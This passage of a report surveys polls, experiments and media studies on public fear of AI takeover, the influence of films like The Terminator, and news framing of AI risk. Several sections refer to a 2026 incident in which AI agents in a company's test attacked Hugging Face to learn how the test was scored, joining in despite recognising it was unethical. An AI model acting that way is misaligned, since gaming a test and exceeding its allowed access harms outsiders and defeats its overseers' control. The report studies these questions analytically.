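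| Russian Field, 3–6 November | 1,800 Russians | Are fears of AI escaping human control justified? | 59% justified; 31% exaggerated |

Support for a pause also depends on which options a poll offers. In Politico's poll, 48% of Americans wanted to pause AI development, 31% wanted it to continue and 22% didn't know. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% chose to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47% chose to slow down. Some of Politico's 48% would probably have chosen slowing down if it had been an option. In October, Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported similar impatience with AI companies in an AP-NORC poll, in which eight in ten also wanted AI kept under human control.

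Politico's poll covered six countries. 72news.ru reports that 51% of people in Britain, 50% in Canada, 48% in France and 45% in Germany see a danger. These figures are more likely to be the shares who want a pause, since the American figure in the same list is 48%, the same as the share of Americans who want one.

It is hard to say how much the events of the summer changed people's minds. In March, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, and in September 53% did. The share who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, a change small enough to be due to chance. But someone could become much more afraid of extinction without changing their mind about AI in daily life, so these polls may have missed a rise in that fear, the change most relevant to this report.

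### Jobs, politics and privacy

People worry at least as much about unemployment as about takeover when pollsters ask about everyday effects. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports on Quinnipiac's March telephone poll of 1,397 adults. Seventy per cent thought AI was likely to reduce the number of jobs, 14 points more than a year earlier, and only 7% thought it would increase them. The 70% isn't directly comparable with the 73% who were concerned about human survival, because one figure measures a prediction and the other a worry.

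Chapman University's yearly survey of American fears allows a fairer comparison, because it asks how afraid people are of many things. Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους* reports the results for April 2026, from 1,221 adults. AI harming politics came third, with 51.9% afraid or very afraid, behind corrupt officials and a new world war. AI harming the economy came seventh, with 49.7%. Both ranked above many older fears three months before the attack on Hugging Face. The report doesn't give a figure for AI takeover.

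People who used AI at least once a week were less likely to fear its effect on politics (46%) than people who never used it (55%). Using AI may reassure people, but people who distrust it may also avoid it.

People's main worry about AI seems to be jobs. TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life*, from August 2026, gives job replacement as the number one fear. A 2023 American survey by Jamie Elsey and David Moss found that most people worried more about problems like unemployment than about human extinction. Most Americans are concerned about extinction when a pollster brings it up, but it probably isn't the first risk they think of.

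### Experts and the public

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compared the views of 1,100 members of the German public with those of 119 academic AI experts. Each person used six-point scales to rate a random 15 of 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years. The researchers converted the averages to a scale from −100 (will not happen) to +100 (will happen).

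| In ten years, AI … | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 |
| has its own consciousness | −52 | −11 |
| considers humans a threat | −47 | −12 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | +18 |
| destroys many jobs | +57 | +46 |
| supervises our private life | +61 | +56 |
| controls what messages we receive | +65 | +52 |
| is misused by criminals | +91 | +68 |

These are average ratings, not percentages of people. A score of −20 could mean that everyone thought an event was slightly unlikely, or that 40% were sure it would happen and 60% were sure it wouldn't.

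Both groups expected crime, surveillance and unemployment much more than extinction. Of the 71 statements, only the one that AI will be humorous divided them more than extinction did. The experts thought extinction very unlikely, while the public thought it only slightly unlikely. The public also thought AI would probably escape human control, while the experts thought it probably wouldn't.

This gap may partly reflect the public's uncertainty rather than the influence of films. The public's answers were generally closer to the middle of the scale than the experts' answers. If people who aren't sure choose a middle answer, they will seem to overestimate what experts consider very unlikely and underestimate what experts consider likely. This could explain why the public gave higher ratings than the experts to consciousness, hostility and extinction, which all feature in the Terminator films,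 and a lower rating to criminal misuse. It can't easily explain the ratings for loss of control, where the two groups were on opposite sides of zero. Films about killer robots also can't easily explain why the public was much more inclined to expect AI to make people lonely (+26, against −22 for the experts).

The experts were also less worried about risks in general and saw more benefits. Benefits affected their overall opinion of AI about three times as strongly as risks did, compared with about twice as strongly for the public. Even so, their average opinion of the 71 statements was slightly negative.

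Brauner and colleagues recruited the experts through their own contacts and by emailing researchers, and 77 of the 119 were from Germany. Each expert rated only 15 statements, so about 25 experts rated each statement. Other experts are much more worried. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within ten years at more than 10%, according to The Straits Times. But someone who thought the chance was 10% could reasonably choose a rating close to "will not happen", so a low rating doesn't necessarily mean that an expert thinks the risk is small enough to ignore.

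The ratings of personal risk are even harder to interpret. The public rated "destroys humanity" at 42, well below "supervises our private life" at 67. Extinction would presumably be worse for them than surveillance, so many people must have considered how likely each event was as well as how bad it would be.

### What kind of danger do people imagine?

More Americans are afraid of what people will do with AI than of what AI will do by itself. When Quinnipiac asked which was the greater concern, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September 2026, most people worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, but a larger majority worried about people using it to harm others. In the German ratings, criminal misuse was also far above loss of control.

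This isn't what we would expect if most people had simply adopted the plot of a film like *The Terminator*, where the human operators stop mattering once the machine becomes self-aware. The German public also thought AI was more likely to escape human control than to become conscious or see humans as a threat. Each person rated a different set of statements, so the averages suggest, but don't prove, that individuals imagined a loss of control without a hostile machine.

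A third of Americans is still a lot of people, but those who chose "autonomous AI agents doing harm" might have been thinking of a machine that hates us, a machine that follows a badly worded order, or the agents that attacked Hugging Face to find out how a test was scored. None of the questions described here separates these possibilities or covers whether people expect a takeover to take a weekend or several decades. The German survey asked about the next ten years, and about a fifth of the British respondents in 2019 expected computers more powerful than humans to affect them in their lifetime, but neither result shows how sudden people expect the change to be.

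Fiction's influence would be easiest to see in people's specific beliefs about how AI could become dangerous. News reports, expert warnings and films can all make people worry about AI, so a high level of worry isn't enough to identify its source. A belief that AI will become dangerous as soon as it becomes conscious would be much stronger evidence of fiction's influence, because that idea is central to Skynet's story but absent from Omohundro's and Bostrom's theoretical arguments.

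A pollster could ask people who expect a disaster to choose between an AI that becomes self-aware and turns against us, one that takes an order too far, one that criminals or governments misuse, and a slow loss of control that nobody notices in time. Skynet, Colossus and the passengers in *WALL·E* each fit a different answer. It would be better to ask people to describe the disaster in their own words first, since some might not have thought of a self-aware machine until they saw it on the list.

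## Does fiction change what people believe about AI?

Researchers could best measure a film's influence by randomly choosing who watches it and then comparing viewers' beliefs with non-viewers'. Few studies of films about AI do this. Most survey people about what they watch and what they think of AI. Surveys cost much less, but they can't show whether the viewing or the opinion came first.

### How a story could change a belief

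Cultivation is the theory that long exposure to recurring media content makes people's picture of the world more like that content. George Gerbner and Larry Gross developed it in the 1970s by studying American television, which showed far more violence than most viewers would ever meet. Heavy viewers gave higher estimates of their own risk of violence than light viewers. The effect is supposed to build up over years, so no single programme matters much. If the theory applies to AI, people who watch the most science fiction should have the ideas closest to what science fiction usually shows. Cultivation effects are generally small. Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan combined five decades of studies in 2021 and found an average correlation of about 0.1, which means that viewing accounts for about 1% of the differences in people's beliefs.

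Narrative transportation is absorption in a story. Psychologists think it makes people less critical of what the story implies, because picturing the scene and worrying about the characters leaves little attention for objections. In 2000, Melanie Green and Timothy Brock published experiments using a story in which a psychiatric patient kills a little girl in a shopping centre. Readers who were more absorbed agreed more with beliefs the story implied, and labelling it fact or fiction made little difference. If films about AI work the same way, a single film could change someone's mind, and the most absorbed viewers should change the most.

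A story could also affect beliefs by giving people an example that is easy to recall. Tversky and Kahneman argued in 1973 that people judge how common something is partly by how easily they can think of examples. Many people believe that more English words begin with K than have K as their third letter, because "kitchen" comes to mind sooner than "ask". Someone asked about AI takeover may similarly think of Skynet at once and so judge a takeover likely. If so, mentioning a film just before the question should make people more worried, at least for a few minutes.

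The last mechanism is less direct: stories may give people material for imagining and discussing the future. The sociologist William Gamson described media content as a resource that people use in conversation, together with their own experience and what they hear from friends. *Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) applies his idea to AI. Someone can use *The Terminator* to explain a fear or as an example of what won't happen. If so, films would affect what people can imagine more than what they expect.

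| Mechanism | Time it needs | Who should change most | How to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cultivation | Years | People who watch the most | Compare heavy and light viewers |
| Narrative transportation | One story | The most absorbed viewers | Show a film and measure absorption |
| Ease of recall | A moment, after a reminder | People with vivid memories of a film | Mention films before asking about AI |
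| Ready-made material | Years, often through hearsay | Anyone who knows the plots | Ask people to imagine a future in their own words |

More than one mechanism could operate at once. Someone might become absorbed in a film at fifteen, see twenty more like it, and still think of the first whenever AI is in the news.

### Are keen viewers more afraid?

Campaigners against autonomous weapons, which attack targets without a human decision, often call them "killer robots". Supporters of the weapons accuse the campaigners of using Hollywood to frighten people. In a survey experiment published in 2018, the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this accusation with a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. They describe the experiment on the website Good Authority.

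Young and Carpenter tested whether people were more opposed to autonomous weapons when the survey called them "killer robots". They also asked everyone which science fiction films and series they had seen. Half the sample answered these questions before giving an opinion on the weapons and the other half afterwards, so only the first half had been reminded of the films and series when they gave their opinion.

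Neither the label nor the order of the questions had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. An earlier survey by Carpenter also found that the label made no difference. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose the weapons, and the most devoted fans opposed them even more strongly when the questions about films came first.

This is only weak support for ease of recall. Most Americans have seen at least one film about a dangerous machine, so a reminder should have affected many people besides the keenest fans. The effect on fans might also be partly chance, because researchers who divide a sample into enough groups will usually find a difference in one of them. Young and Carpenter conclude that most people's opposition comes from the weapons, not from films. Only a few people mentioned science fiction when asked to explain their views in their own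 words.

Opposing autonomous weapons is also different from fearing superintelligence. A weapon that does exactly what its commander wants could still be a bad idea, and many objections to such weapons are about law and responsibility.

People who watch a lot of science fiction tend to view other technologies more favourably than everyone else does. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) found in a national survey of Americans that people who watched more science fiction were also more supportive of AI. If frightening films simply made people afraid of AI, we would expect these viewers to be less supportive.

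Researchers found the same pattern for technologies that don't exist yet. In February 2024 they asked 1,015 American adults about copying human minds into computers (mind uploading) and making other planets habitable (terraforming). They measured science fiction viewing in four steps, from less than a few times a month to nearly every day, and support on a five-point scale. Each step up in viewing was associated with about 0.31 points more support for mind uploading and 0.16 points more for terraforming, after allowing for age, gender, education, income, politics, religion and interest in science news. The most frequent viewers were therefore about 0.9 points more favourable to mind uploading than people who hardly ever watched. Following science news was associated with an even larger difference.

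The same survey tested narrative transportation by asking viewers how immersed they felt in science fiction. More immersed people were more likely to support changing other planets and to expect both technologies. However, the researchers gave people who rarely or never watched science fiction an immersion score of zero. The score therefore partly measured how often people watched, and some of the apparent effect of immersion may be due to viewing itself.

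Science fiction often shows mind uploading going horribly wrong. In an episode of the television series *Black Mirror*, for example, a man keeps copied minds as prisoners and makes them work as servants. Such stories may still make a technology attractive because they show it working. David Kirby, who studies science in films, gives the example of *The Lawnmower Man* (1992), a horror film that made people enthusiastic about virtual reality.

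A simpler explanation is that people who already like technology choose to watch science fiction. Suppose films have no effect on anyone, and a town of 1,000 people has 300 technology enthusiasts.

| | People | Watch a lot of science fiction | Support AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | 300 | 60% | 70% |
| Everyone else | 700 | 20% | 40% |

The town has 320 heavy viewers, of whom 180 are enthusiasts. If viewing makes no difference within either group, 182 of the heavy viewers (57%) support AI, compared with 308 of the other 680 people (45%). A survey would find a 12-percentage-point gap even though no film had changed anyone's mind. Researchers can reduce this problem by adjusting for people's interest in technology, but only to the extent that their questions measure it well.

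Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues (2025), in *Artists or art thieves?*, surveyed 1,035 Americans about AI image generators. The survey included an experiment that tested the effect of social media messages by randomly assigning which tweets people read. The experiment did not vary which films people watched, so the evidence about science fiction comes from comparing people who had chosen for themselves what to watch.

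### What one film did

Appel, Krause and colleagues, in *Meaning Through Fiction*, avoided self-selection by assigning films at random. They showed 29 students *Robot & Frank* (2012), in which an ageing jewel thief with a failing memory befriends the robot that looks after him. Another 27 watched *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2012), a comedy about a man who says he has built a time machine. The students answered questions straight after the film and again about two weeks later.

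The robot in *Robot & Frank* is very unlike Skynet. Its goal is to keep Frank healthy, which its makers would recognise, but it has a poor sense of that goal's limits and helps him plan burglaries because a hobby is good for his health. But it also encourages Frank to erase its memory when that would protect him.

The table compares the two groups on five-point scales. The p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if the film had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

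| | Difference straight after the film | Difference two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Has a clear idea of what service robots for older people could do | +1.00 (p < 0.001) | +0.97 (p < 0.001) |
| Would buy or use such a robot | +0.16 (p = 0.54) | +0.12 (p = 0.65) |

The film gave students a much clearer idea of what such a robot could do, and the effect had hardly faded after two weeks. The film didn't make them significantly more willing to use one, but with so few students, the result is compatible with anything from a drop in willingness of about a third of a point to a rise of about two-thirds.

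Appel and colleagues emphasise an indirect effect. Students who understood the robots better felt that such robots fitted better with their own lives and principles, and those students were more willing to use one. Multiplying the three links gives the size of this effect:

1.00 × 0.38 × 0.79 ≈ 0.30

Only the first link was tested by random assignment. The other two are correlations and could run the other way, since students who already liked robots may have been more inclined to say they understood them. The film's total effect was smaller than 0.30, so if the indirect effect is real, the film must also have reduced students' willingness in some other way. The researchers suggest that a clearer idea of a technology can also put people off.

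The experiment doesn't support narrative transportation. Students found the two films equally absorbing, with average scores of 5.18 and 5.21 out of 7, and the more absorbed viewers of *Robot & Frank* didn't respond differently from the rest. But a group of 29 is too small to rule out a modest difference.

Appel and colleagues also describe two related experiments. In one, people who read a short story about a robot found it less eerie than people who read a leaflet about it, so the format can matter. In the other, by David Rapp and colleagues, people used information from stories to answer questions about the real world, but did so less often when the stories were fantasy than when they had ordinary settings. Viewers may similarly learn less about real computers from a film about time-travelling assassins than from one set in a plausible near future.

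A study that used *Robot & Frank* can't show how people respond to a hostile AI, and the researchers acknowledge that a film about a dangerous invention might have more negative effects. If such a film worked in the same way, viewers would have a much clearer picture of an AI takeover afterward, but not necessarily a stronger belief that one will happen.

### Does it matter whether people find films realistic?

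*Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (Nader, Toprac and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 1,222 Americans in spring 2020, with quotas for age, education and gender. Respondents could choose as many answers as they liked when asked what AI can do. Of these, 624 people (51%) chose replacing human jobs, 532 (44%) chose surveillance and only 228 (19%) chose taking over the world.

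The survey also asked where people got their information about AI, and 560 said entertainment. They were no more likely than others to believe that AI can take over the world. They were more likely to believe that it can replace jobs and carry out surveillance, but so were people who got their information from the news. Many people used both sources, and some may have paid more attention to AI.

People's opinions of the films mattered more than whether they used them as a source. The study compared people who found entertainment's portrayals of AI realistic with those who found them unrealistic. The last column of the table gives the p-value from a simple chi-square test on the published counts.

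| Belief | Portrayals realistic | Portrayals unrealistic | Odds ratio | Published p | Recalculated p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can take over the world | 108 of 455 (24%) | 33 of 175 (19%) | 1.3 | 0.005 | 0.19 |
| AI can replace human jobs | 247 of 455 (54%) | 120 of 175 (69%) | 0.5 | < 0.001 | 0.001 |
| AI can run surveillance on people | 207 of 455 (45%) | 104 of 175 (59%) | 0.6 | 0.003 | 0.002 |
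| I could have an emotional relationship with an AI | 153 of 361 (42%) | 23 of 149 (15%) | 4.0 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| I am optimistic about the future of AI | 300 of 362 (83%) | 77 of 121 (64%) | 2.8 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |

An odds ratio divides one group's odds of holding a belief by another's, where the odds are the number of people who hold the belief divided by the number who don't. In the first row, the odds are 108 to 347 in one group and 33 to 142 in the other, so the odds ratio is 1.3. Nader and colleagues describe their ratios as how many times "more likely" people are to hold a belief, which exaggerates the larger ones. For example, people who found the portrayals realistic were about 2.7 times as likely to imagine an emotional relationship with an AI (42% against 15%), but the odds ratio is four.

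The result for takeover is much less certain than its published p-value suggests. Of the 630 people in the first row, 141 thought AI could take over the world. If opinions about realism made no difference, we would expect about 102 of them in the first group and 39 in the second. The actual numbers were 108 and 33, so only about six people were in an unexpected place. The test adds up the differences for all four counts, including the people who didn't think AI could take over:

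χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² ÷ expected ≈ 1.7

A value at least this large would occur by chance about 19% of the time. The other four results in the table remain significant.

It isn't clear where the published p-value of 0.005 comes from. The researchers grouped answers into "agree", "neither" and "disagree", so their test may have included people who had no opinion about realism. If the remaining 592 respondents were all in the "neither" group, 87 of them (15%) must have said that AI can take over the world, because 228 people said so in total. A test on the three groups then gives a p-value of about 0.001, which is significant but doesn't match the published value.

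Even a significant result of this kind would be hard to interpret. The 592 people also chose jobs and surveillance less often than either of the other groups, perhaps because people without strong opinions select fewer answers. The description of the methods is also confusing. According to the paper, the researchers didn't use chi-square tests on questions that allowed several answers, and the takeover question was one of these.

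The direction of influence is also unclear. Someone who already thinks that AI can take over the world has a good reason to call a film about a takeover realistic, so the film may not have caused the belief. The question about realism also didn't name a film or show, and ratings of individual titles varied widely. A majority called the AI in *Black Mirror*, *Her* and *I, Robot* realistic, but only 35% said so of the *Terminator* series and 29% of *The Matrix*. People who found entertainment realistic may have been thinking of Samantha, the AI in *Her*, which would explain why their answers predicted their views on emotional relationships much better than their views on takeover.

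Nader and colleagues also showed clips from *Terminator 2* and several other films to focus groups of students and university staff. Only one participant thought a doomsday scenario was realistic, and that person rejected the films' version, expecting instead an AI that was brilliant in one way and "extremely stupid in another way", which might destroy the world while trying to optimise some product. This imagined AI is much closer to Bostrom's paperclip maximiser than to Skynet.

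### Imagining the worst

People often say that science fiction has influenced their views of AI. In *A Survey of Beliefs and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Santos, Silva and colleagues (2023) found that 113 of 121 respondents reported some influence, though only 16 called it extreme. The researchers had recruited partly through science fiction and AI forums on Reddit, and about a third of the respondents had doctorates. In *Shaping Machines in Our Image* (2026), 67.5% of 151 students surveyed at the Central University of Jammu in India named science fiction films as a primary influence.

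These figures show what people think influenced them, and people could easily be wrong about that. A person may remember *The Terminator* vividly but have learned to distrust computers from bad customer service systems. Others may not notice an influence at all. Eight of the 60 people Vicsek and Pinter interviewed said science fiction hadn't influenced them, but seven of those eight had already brought it up unprompted.

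Vicsek and Pinter interviewed Budapest university students aged 19 to 23, none of whom studied science or technology. Thirty interviews took place in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT, and thirty in 2024 and 2025. The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad future with AI and robots, and a very good one, regardless of how likely they were. They asked separately what the student expected, which let the researchers distinguish what students could imagine from what they believed.

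The students easily imagined bad futures, which often resembled films. They described wars against robots, machine dictatorships and people with nothing left to do. About a third of the students sometimes named a film instead of explaining, and one described the bad future as "Like the Matrix!" Of the 60 students, 50 brought up science fiction without being prompted, although only 15 said they liked it. One said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." Many had picked up the plots from jokes, conversations and the internet.

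Students described good futures in much less detail. They hoped for better healthcare or safer countries, and the only films they mentioned as positive examples were *Star Wars*, *Elysium* and *Her*. Many of their good futures were like the present with more convenient appliances. One student described smart homes and compared the future to the way robot vacuum cleaners already help. Vicsek and Pinter use the term "AI futures imagination gap" for people's ability to describe bad futures with AI in far more detail than good ones.

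However, most of the students didn't expect the bad futures to happen. They thought films exaggerated real problems to keep audiences interested, and usually placed similar events 100 to 200 years in the future. Only two considered science fiction highly realistic, and six considered it completely unrealistic. A few became suspicious of the films' gloom and developed a more favourable view of AI.

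The students thought a better vacuum cleaner more likely than a robot war, which is hard to reconcile with a simple version of ease of recall. If people judged likelihood by how easily a future came to mind, the robot war should have seemed more likely. The interviews fit the idea of ready-made material much better, since the students used films to illustrate a possibility and then rejected or weakened it.

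The idea is also harder to disprove, because almost any mention of a film counts as using it. The interviewers may have encouraged such mentions by asking about "a very negative future to which robots and artificial intelligence contribute". That is practically a request for the plot of a science fiction film, and a student who had never thought about the subject would have little else to draw on.

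Films may not be the main cause of the imagination gap, either. Happiness is hard to describe in any story, and far more people read Dante's *Inferno* than his *Paradiso*. A single disaster is enough to make a bad future vivid, but a good future requires many things to go right. Researchers could test this by asking the same students to imagine good and bad futures for public libraries, which rarely appear in science fiction. If the good futures were as vague as those for AI, films about AI would be a less likely explanation.

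The second group of students relied less on films. Many had used ChatGPT or an image generator, and they talked more about misinformation, unemployment and fairness. Some thought that using these tools had shown them how much films exaggerated, but others weren't reassured and wondered what would come next if a machine could already talk so fluently. Different students took part in each round, and AI was much more prominent in the news by the second, so the researchers can't attribute the whole change to using AI.

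Vicsek and Pinter worry that people who can describe only what they want to avoid may leave companies and engineers to decide what to aim for. They recommend backcasting, in which a group agrees on a future it wants and then works backwards to find the steps to it. They also worry that remote, dramatic dangers distract people from problems such as biased algorithms. Their interviews can't show how much this happens in the wider population, and Nader and colleagues found that Americans were much more likely to associate AI with unemployment and surveillance than with a takeover.

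### A better experiment

Given these studies, a film about a killer machine probably doesn't frighten most of its audience in a lasting, straightforward way. *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, a Hungarian review of English-language research published up to 2025, similarly concludes that the effect on ordinary people is complex and depends heavily on context. But fiction could have had a large influence that none of these methods would detect.

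Almost everyone already knows the stories. Kelley and colleagues mention a 2016 CBS News survey in which only 19% of people had seen none of several films about AI, and some of that 19% must have known about the Terminator anyway. So comparing heavy viewers with light viewers can't measure an effect that both groups share. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described a similar problem in medicine. If everyone smoked twenty cigarettes a day, studies comparing people would suggest that lung cancer was a genetic disease, because smoking couldn't explain why some people got it and others didn't.

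An experiment can still measure what one more film adds, but it needs a lot of people. Suppose a film raised the share who believe in an AI takeover from 19% to 24%, which is about the difference in Nader and colleagues' first row. Researchers would need roughly 1,050 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, and Appel and colleagues had fewer than 30 in each. Their participants were also young students, mostly women, who may respond differently from older people who saw *Colossus* at the cinema in 1970.

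These researchers also measured outcomes too general to show whether fiction makes people expect a single-minded machine. They asked about support for a technology, willingness to use a robot, or whether AI can take over the world. Like the pollsters, they didn't ask what goals people expect a powerful AI to have or how quickly they expect it to take over. People who see *Terminator 2* might become no more worried about AI but much more convinced that any disaster will be sudden.

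Researchers could test this by making several versions of the same short film. The AI could have a single goal in some versions and several goals in others, and it could take over in a day or in twenty years. Each group of viewers would watch one version, and another group would watch a film without AI. Everyone would then describe how they think a powerful AI would behave, and again a month later. If only the versions with a one-day takeover led viewers to expect a fast takeover, that would be much better evidence of fiction's influence than any of the correlations above.

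Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025), in *The Science Fiction Science Method*, propose experiments of this general kind, in which researchers simulate a future technology and assign people to different versions of it. They admit there are serious doubts about the validity of such experiments, since people may not react to an imagined technology as they would to a real one. This is less of a problem when the experiment measures what people believe after a story. The comparison film also matters. The experiment in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* includes a group that reads alarming articles about AI, but it can't isolate what a plot and characters add.

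The results might depend on when the experiment took place. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), people worked with an AI to imagine how a distant policy problem might affect them personally. The closer the problem felt, the more their attitudes differed from other people's, and the relationship was about 50% stronger for satellites than for science funding. Science funding had received about 30 times as much news coverage, and *The As-If Machine* suggests that opinions on it were already more settled. If the same is true of AI, *The Terminator* had a much better chance of shaping opinions in 1984 than a similar film would have now that people can compare fictional AI with the AI on their phones.

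## How does the news frame AI risk, and what do the frames do?

Two accurate news reports can give readers very different ideas of the same event, because each reporter chooses what to put in the headline, whom to quote and what to leave out. A frame is a way of presenting an issue that makes some aspects prominent. In 1993 the political scientist Robert Entman listed four things this emphasis can do: define a problem, identify its cause, make a moral judgement and recommend a remedy. Not every report does all four, but a short phrase can do several. The invented headline "Reckless lab unleashes rogue AI" contains a problem, a cause and a judgement.

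A reporter could frame the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as a story about machines with a will of their own or about a company that failed to control its tests. The table outlines an imaginary report for each frame.

| | Machines with a will of their own | A company's failure of control |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | "AI agents break out and attack" | "OpenAI test goes wrong and hits another company" |
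| Problem | AI agents ignore the limits people set | A company's experiment harmed an outsider |
| Cause | The agents were determined to pass the test | The company set impossible tasks and didn't keep the agents apart |
| Judgement | The agents knew they were doing wrong | The company was careless |
| Remedy | Stop building such agents until people can control them | Inspections, legal liability and more secure testing |

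Both versions agree with METR's findings, but each leaves out about half of them. On its own, the story about wilful machines might lead readers to forget that a company was running them. Readers might also conclude from the story about a careless company alone that better security would be enough, even though the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and joined in anyway. Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio are more worried about people forgetting the company. According to *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), they argue that an AI system includes the people around it, and that debates about AI risk can confuse a machine's autonomy with the human autonomy that leads to harm.

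Researchers who study thousands of articles rarely record all four of Entman's functions. They usually record the topic, such as jobs or extinction, or the tone, both of which are easier to count. The two reports in the table have the same topic and are equally gloomy, so researchers using this method could treat them as identical.

### Thirty years of *The New York Times*

For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Fast and Horvitz searched the more than three million articles *The New York Times* had published since January 1986. They found over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", and paid three people to read each one. The readers rated how optimistic each paragraph was about AI and marked which hopes or fears from a list it expressed.

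Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period. Both kinds became much more common after 2009. The share of AI articles that raised the fear of losing control of AI more than tripled between the 1980s and the end of the period.

That increase began from a very low level. The researchers found only 231 mentions of losing control in thirty years, or fewer than eight a year. They also counted a paragraph as expressing a fear if just one of its three readers had marked it. When they checked this rule on paragraphs marked for concern about military uses of AI, about a fifth did not express that concern.

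Some of the articles about losing control were quite restrained. One from 2009 reported that computer scientists were debating whether to limit research that could lead to a loss of human control over computer systems, which did tasks ranging from waging war to chatting with customers on the phone. Fast and Horvitz's definition of loss of control is more dramatic and gives Skynet and *Ex Machina* as examples.

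One newspaper can't represent the whole press, but the researchers found a similar rise in Reddit comments about losing control of AI between 2010 and 2015.

### Coverage since ChatGPT

In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The statement attracted a lot of press attention, and critics have since complained that coverage of AI is apocalyptic. *Dream machine* (2026) blames online advertising, which gives publishers a financial reason to sensationalise AI. It claims that journalists often write about killer robots and human extinction instead of practical concerns such as privacy and copyright.

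Most coverage doesn't fit this description. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) collected English-language online news from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. It used the AI model GPT-4o to find 16,312 articles that mentioned harm from AI and to sort the harms into categories. An article could belong to more than one category.

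| Kind of harm | Share of articles about harm |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political manipulation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related, such as discrimination and loss of privacy | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as relying too much on AI | 14.2% |
| Unsafe content, such as abusive images | 8.3% |
| Existential, such as extinction or loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental, such as carbon emissions | 1.9% |

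Existential risk appeared in about one in fourteen of the articles in which the model found harm, or roughly 1,180. The model found no harm in more than 26,000 other articles, so less than 3% of the full sample mentioned existential risk.

The critics could reply that existential risk still got almost four times as much coverage as environmental damage, which is already happening. An average over nearly three years could also hide a few weeks in 2023 when extinction dominated the news. The figures are approximate. About 15% of GPT-4o's labels were plainly wrong when the researchers compared them with those of human coders. The researchers could also get the text of only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, often because of paywalls.

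Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk somewhat more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%). *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same researchers, found that when American outlets covered the safety and failings of AI systems, right-leaning ones focused on extinction and loss of control, while left-leaning ones focused on inadequate systems, such as a chatbot whose crude safety rules were easy to break. The study counts both as "AI system safety", although an AI that is too powerful is a very different problem from one that is too unreliable. The researchers support this contrast with examples and didn't count how often each framing appeared.

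Piper and Pearman (2026) came closer to measuring frames in *The Many Morals of AI*. They asked two AI models to write a one-sentence moral, like that of a fable, for each of 8,924 articles about AI from 12 news organisations. The morals for North American articles were more likely to be about risk, greed and bias, and less likely to be about progress and cooperation, than those for articles from China, India and the Middle East.

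About 33% of the North American articles on AI were negative in tone, compared with 13–15% in the other regions. But the same North American outlets were more negative about other subjects, with 41% of those articles negative in tone. North American articles on AI were also 15 percentage points more likely to have a cautionary moral than those from elsewhere, but this gap shrank to 5 points when Piper and Pearman allowed for differences in tone.

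Adjusting for tone may remove part of what the researchers want to measure, since an article may be gloomy because it describes a dangerous AI. The articles on other subjects also weren't a random sample of the news, because they all came from a search for "AI". The category of cautionary morals includes ethics and regulation, so such a moral need not be about extinction.

Media views of AI differ by region. A study cited in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) found that Chinese state-aligned media expressed national pride and optimism about AI and hardly mentioned risks.

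None of the three studies covers articles published after autumn 2024, although Piper and Pearman's study appeared in October 2026. More recent figures measure the amount of coverage, not its framing. In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026), the share of *Wall Street Journal* articles related to AI risks in general rises from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also shows an overall rise in media reports of AI incidents up to August 2026, which could reflect more accidents, more interest from journalists, or both.

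Neither source can show whether journalists blamed the machines or the companies for what happened in 2026. Researchers could find out by applying Entman's four functions to coverage of the Hugging Face attack, and they could base their initial categories on the two imaginary reports above.

### Killer robots in the pictures

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, has complained about the pictures in news articles about AI risk. Its list of AI myths describes a typical article as showing an evil-looking robot with a weapon and suggesting that robots will kill us because they have become conscious or evil. The institute thinks a very capable system whose goals conflicted with ours would need only an internet connection to harm us, not a metal body.

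A picture can frame an article before anyone reads it. A photograph of the Terminator presents the problem as a hostile robot and suggests fighting or banning robots as the remedy, even if the article is about badly specified goals.

Nobody seems to have a reliable figure for how often newspapers use these pictures. Fast and Horvitz found a link between AI articles and the keyword "science fiction" in every period, but it was strongest in the early 1990s, well before the recent warnings about extinction. But they studied keywords and paragraphs, so they would have missed any pictures. The more recent studies also covered only text, so a careful article about AI safety would be classified the same way whether the picture above it showed a computer scientist or a metal skull with red eyes.

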